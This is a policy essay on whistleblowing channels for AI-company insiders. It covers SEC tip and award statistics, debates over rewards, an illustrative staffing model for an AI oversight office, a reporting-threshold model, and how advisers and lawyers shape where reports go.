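Protecting whistleblowers from retaliation is harder than it looks. The SEC (2024) told Senator Grassley in a letter that it had brought only five enforcement actions over retaliation since its whistleblower programme began in 2011, and 23 over attempts to stop people reporting. Whistleblowers can also sue on their own, so these figures don't cover all enforcement, but they suggest that even a large agency seldom takes up a dismissed employee's case.

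The ninth seems partly misjudged for AI. An engineer who distrusts her chief executive will not trust an office more because he endorses it. She would learn more from a yearly count of how often the office acted on reports. Britain's financial regulator already publishes such a count.

### Do rewards bring more reports, or better ones?

Beri and Baker base their case for rewards mostly on other people's research. They cite Niklas Wallmeier's 2023 review of experiments, which found that rewards make people more likely to report wrongdoing. A 2024 report by the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, also found that rewards increase the number of reports, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments*.

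There is less evidence about the quality of the information. Better Markets (2025), a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, credits the SEC's programme with enforcement actions that produced more than $6 billion in sanctions. Some of the information is clearly excellent, but nobody knows how many of the whistleblowers who provided it would have come forward without the prospect of money, and the SEC's secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to find out.

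The SEC received about 27,000 whistleblower tips in fiscal 2025, about 12,000 of them from two people, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). The same two people had sent more than 14,000 of the roughly 25,000 tips the year before. Excluding their tips, the number rose from under 11,000 to about 15,000, a much faster increase than in the overall total.

Awards have recovered from their low in 2025. *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026) reports that 65 people received more than $158 million in fiscal 2026, up from 48 people and $60 million the year before. The SEC had denied every claim it decided in the first quarter, so that quarter was a poor guide to the rest of the year. Future awards could still shrink, because they are a share of the sanctions the SEC collects. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026)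 reports that the SEC brought only 348 enforcement actions in fiscal 2026 and obtained about $1.1 billion, continuing a decline.

Tips went up in 2025 while awards went down, but this is weak evidence that money doesn't matter. Awards usually come years after tips, and few people thinking about reporting check the latest totals.

#### Weak claims

One objection to rewards is that they attract people with little to report. In fiscal 2025, the SEC denied awards to 275 people and barred five from the programme for frivolous claims. But most denials don't mean the tip was false. The SEC also refuses an award when investigators never used the information, or when the person had already received an official request for it.

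Beri and Baker reply that false reports do little damage to compliance unless they lead to punishment. A company that expects a fine whether or not it obeys the law has less reason to obey, so the office must avoid punishing the innocent. Their argument is sound, but it leaves out the work of reading the reports. The SEC can handle 12,000 tips from two people, but a small AI office might not cope with a hundred, especially if they arrive anonymously and the office can't tell that one person wrote them.

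#### Delay and skipping the employer

Rewards might also tempt employees to go straight to the government without giving the company a chance to fix the problem. The SEC tries to counter this by raising awards for people who used internal channels. According to SEC data cited in *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, three-quarters of award recipients first raised the matter internally. This is reassuring, but the figure excludes whistleblowers who received no award.

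A percentage award also gives an insider a reason to wait while the wrongdoing and the eventual penalty grow. The SEC reduced eight awards in fiscal 2025 for unreasonable delay, so some applicants do delay, perhaps for this reason. Delay could be much worse in an AI case than in a fraud case, because nobody can recall a stolen model, whereas investors can sometimes get their money back.

#### Conscience and the size of the penalty

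Payment could also deter people who would have reported out of conscience. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites research suggesting that when wrongdoing provokes strong ethical objections, rewards may be unnecessary or counterproductive, and a legal duty to report may be enough. Wallmeier found the experimental evidence on this conflicting. Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million at OpenAI with no reward on offer. Few people can afford to do that, and a reward may help those who can't.

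A bigger problem is that percentage rewards fit the current AI laws badly. California's maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, so an award of 10% to 30% would be $100,000 to $300,000, well below the median yearly pay that Anthropic engineers report. The SEC would pay nothing on a $1 million penalty, because its programme requires sanctions above that amount. And if a danger breaks no law, there is no penalty to share. Percentage rewards would therefore favour an insider who can prove that a company made a false statement over one who has found a lawful but dangerous capability. Beri and Baker's second recommendation, higher penalties, would solve only the problem of small awards. A legislature could pay for warnings about lawful dangers from a fund, based on how valuable the office judges each warning to be.

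### How an office sorts its reports

At the SEC, the Office of Market Intelligence sorts whistleblower tips along with every other complaint and referral. At least two attorneys evaluate each one, according to the National Law Review. The office had 22 attorneys in April 2024, plus two on temporary assignment, and it had processed more than 40,000 items in fiscal 2023. If those 24 attorneys did all the reading, each would have made about 13 evaluations every working day.

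The workload has since grown, with the SEC receiving a record 53,753 tips, complaints and referrals in fiscal 2025. Securities Docket's *GAO Report Finds 18% Decrease in SEC Enforcement Division Staff* describes heavy staff losses in the division that sorts them. GAO, Congress's investigative arm, interviewed 61 SEC employees, and 33 said that departing colleagues had unique knowledge or specialist expertise.

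An AI office would get far fewer reports, but each could take much longer to assess. Suppose, using invented figures throughout, that it receives 400 reports in a year and employs four technical specialists, who each have 1,500 hours for this work. Non-technical staff read every report first. They close or refer 280, such as complaints about a chatbot's subscription fees, and pass the other 120 to the specialists.

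| Stage | Reports | Specialist hours per report | Total specialist hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reading by other staff | 400 | 0 | 0 |
| Quick technical check | 120 | 10 | 1,200 |
| Detailed assessment, including repeating tests | 30 | 80 | 2,400 |
| Help with a full investigation | 8 | 300 | 2,400 |

The total is 6,000 hours, exactly what the four specialists have. Eight serious reports reach an investigation.

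If two specialists leave for jobs at AI companies, the remaining two have 3,000 hours. The quick checks still take 1,200, which leaves 1,800. Finding one serious report takes almost four detailed assessments on average, or 300 hours, and investigating it takes another 300. The office can therefore finish three serious cases instead of eight. Losing half the specialists cuts the number of finished cases by more than half because the quick checks take as long as before.

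Weak reports have a similar effect. If a new reward brought in 120 more reports that reached the quick check and then failed it, an office with all four specialists would spend another 1,200 hours on them and finish six serious cases. To finish more serious cases than it did before the reward, the office would need more than two extra serious reports and the staff to investigate them.

An understaffed office is unlikely to drop cases at random. It will pursue reports that a lawyer can check against company documents, while those that need a biologist wait, perhaps until after the AI model is on sale. California's attorney general planned to rely on outside consultants, who can supply the missing expertise if they are available within days.

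Worse, the first reader may close a serious report by mistake, and then nobody will look for it. First readers should be trained to check whether each report suggests that something irreversible is about to happen, and whether its evidence needs an expert to interpret it. If either is true, the report should go to a specialist the same day. This would be better than having a specialist reread a random tenth of the closed files. In the example, that means 28 of 280, and if four of the 280 were serious, the sample would have only about a one-in-three chance of including any of them.

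Bloomberg Government's *SEC’s Motives for AI Adoption Could Strengthen Market Oversight* proposes that the SEC use generative AI to rank tips by how specific and verifiable they are. That would help the agency handle a large number of tips, but a vague first message from a frightened engineer might rank low. An office that oversees AI companies would also have to avoid sending an insider's report to a model run by the company the insider is accusing.

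### How results affect the next insider

An office that drops serious reports will probably receive fewer of them. *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (2026), a mathematical model of reporting in Britain's National Health Service, sets out the calculation. A person reports only if the chance that someone will validate the concern is greater than

(P + c) / (B + P)

where B is the benefit to the whistleblower if the report is validated, P is the punishment if it isn't, and c is the cost of making it.

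Suppose, using invented values, that a whistleblower gains 100 if the report succeeds (B), suffers a punishment of 60 if it fails (P), and bears a burden of 20 either way (c). Reporting is then worthwhile only if the chance of success is at least 50%, which is (60 + 20) / (100 + 60). If a law against retaliation cuts P to 20, the threshold falls to 33%. A reward that raises B to 180 also lowers the threshold to 33%, even if the punishment stays at 60.

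The full-strength office in the earlier example validated all eight serious reports, so the whistleblower would report to it with or without the new law. The depleted office validated three of eight, so she would stay silent unless she had either the protection or the reward.

The model also shows that if the recipient turns down every report, better whistleblower protection may bring in more reports without leading to any more validated investigations. The law could then appear to succeed while achieving nothing, so the number of validated investigations is a better measure of an office than the number of reports it receives. The model's thresholds shouldn't be taken literally, because real people also report when they expect to fail, as the moral motives in Beri and Baker's sample suggest.

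### Advice before a report

If insiders could first ask someone whether their concern makes sense, a reporting office would receive fewer weak reports, and some strong ones would be better prepared. AIWI, the charity that surveyed AI employees about their confidence in government, runs a service for this called Third Opinion.

An insider sends a question through a Tor-based tool. AIWI and the insider choose independent experts, AIWI contacts them, and the insider can then discuss the question with them anonymously. According to AIWI's *Third Opinion*, the aim is to get an expert view without revealing confidential information. For example, an engineer could ask, without naming the model or the company, whether a sudden drop in how often a model refuses dangerous requests would normally delay a release.

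If the experts say such drops are routine and easy to fix, she may decide not to report. If they are alarmed, AIWI helps her find legal advice from organisations whose conversations with clients are privileged, so a court generally can't force them to reveal what was said. Conversations with the technical experts aren't privileged, and a very specific question could reveal which company it concerns. She should keep the question general and save the documents for a lawyer, since federal trade-secret immunity covers confidential disclosures to a lawyer about a suspected violation of law.

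AIWI says that most insiders seek support far too late. It has an interest in saying so, but its case studies of AI and technology whistleblowers support the point indirectly, because most people raised their concerns internally first and usually went outside only when that failed. By then, an insider may have written to managers from a company account or discussed the problem with a friend at another laboratory. If her employer already knows who she is, a lawyer can't restore her anonymity.

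### Why the adviser often picks the recipient

Most engineers don't know which law protects which disclosure. In an article for Bloomberg Government, whistleblower lawyers Alexis Ronickher and Isabel Rothberg describe the state and federal rules as a patchwork. A lawyer therefore has to decide what kind of wrongdoing the facts amount to, which largely determines who receives the disclosure.

A listed AI company might tell the public and its investors that an outside team tested its new model for bioweapons risk, when the team had tested an older version. One lawyer may see a misleading statement to investors and file with the SEC. Another may see a false statement under SB 53 and write to the California attorney general. A lawyer in Dublin may think first of the EU's AI Office. All three would be right about the law, but the offices differ greatly in their powers and in how many of their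 staff understand model testing.

Money can also influence the choice of office. *Going Darker*, a law review article on the SEC programme's secrecy, estimates that as much as 25% of the programme's award money goes to lawyers and other intermediaries. A report to California's hotline or the AI Office brings no award to share, so a lawyer who works for a percentage has a reason to prefer the SEC even where its staff are less able to judge the evidence. But percentage fees also let an engineer with no savings hire an excellent lawyer. She should ask how the lawyer gets paid and whether a second report to another office would put the award at risk.

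Nonprofit advisers don't have this incentive, but some have political aims. AIWI (then called OAISIS) and Psst.org, a nonprofit that supports technology whistleblowers, appear among the organisations behind the Center for AI Policy's *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees*, which urges Congress to pass Senator Grassley's bill. An organisation campaigning for a new law may see more value in a public hearing than its client does if she just wants to keep her job. Nothing suggests that either organisation has put its campaign ahead of a client, and a good adviser would discuss this difference in aims openly.

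Government offices could make insiders less dependent on any one adviser by answering basic questions themselves. The SEC's whistleblower office returned more than 3,500 calls in fiscal 2023, typically within three business days. Many callers wanted to know how the agency would protect their identity or whether it was the right place for their report. Beri and Baker propose that an AI office also tell people whether they have reasonable cause to report. That could give an insider confidence, but a court might later disagree, so the legislature should protect anyone who relied on the office's answer in good faith. The office should also take such questions from a lawyer who doesn't name the client or the company.
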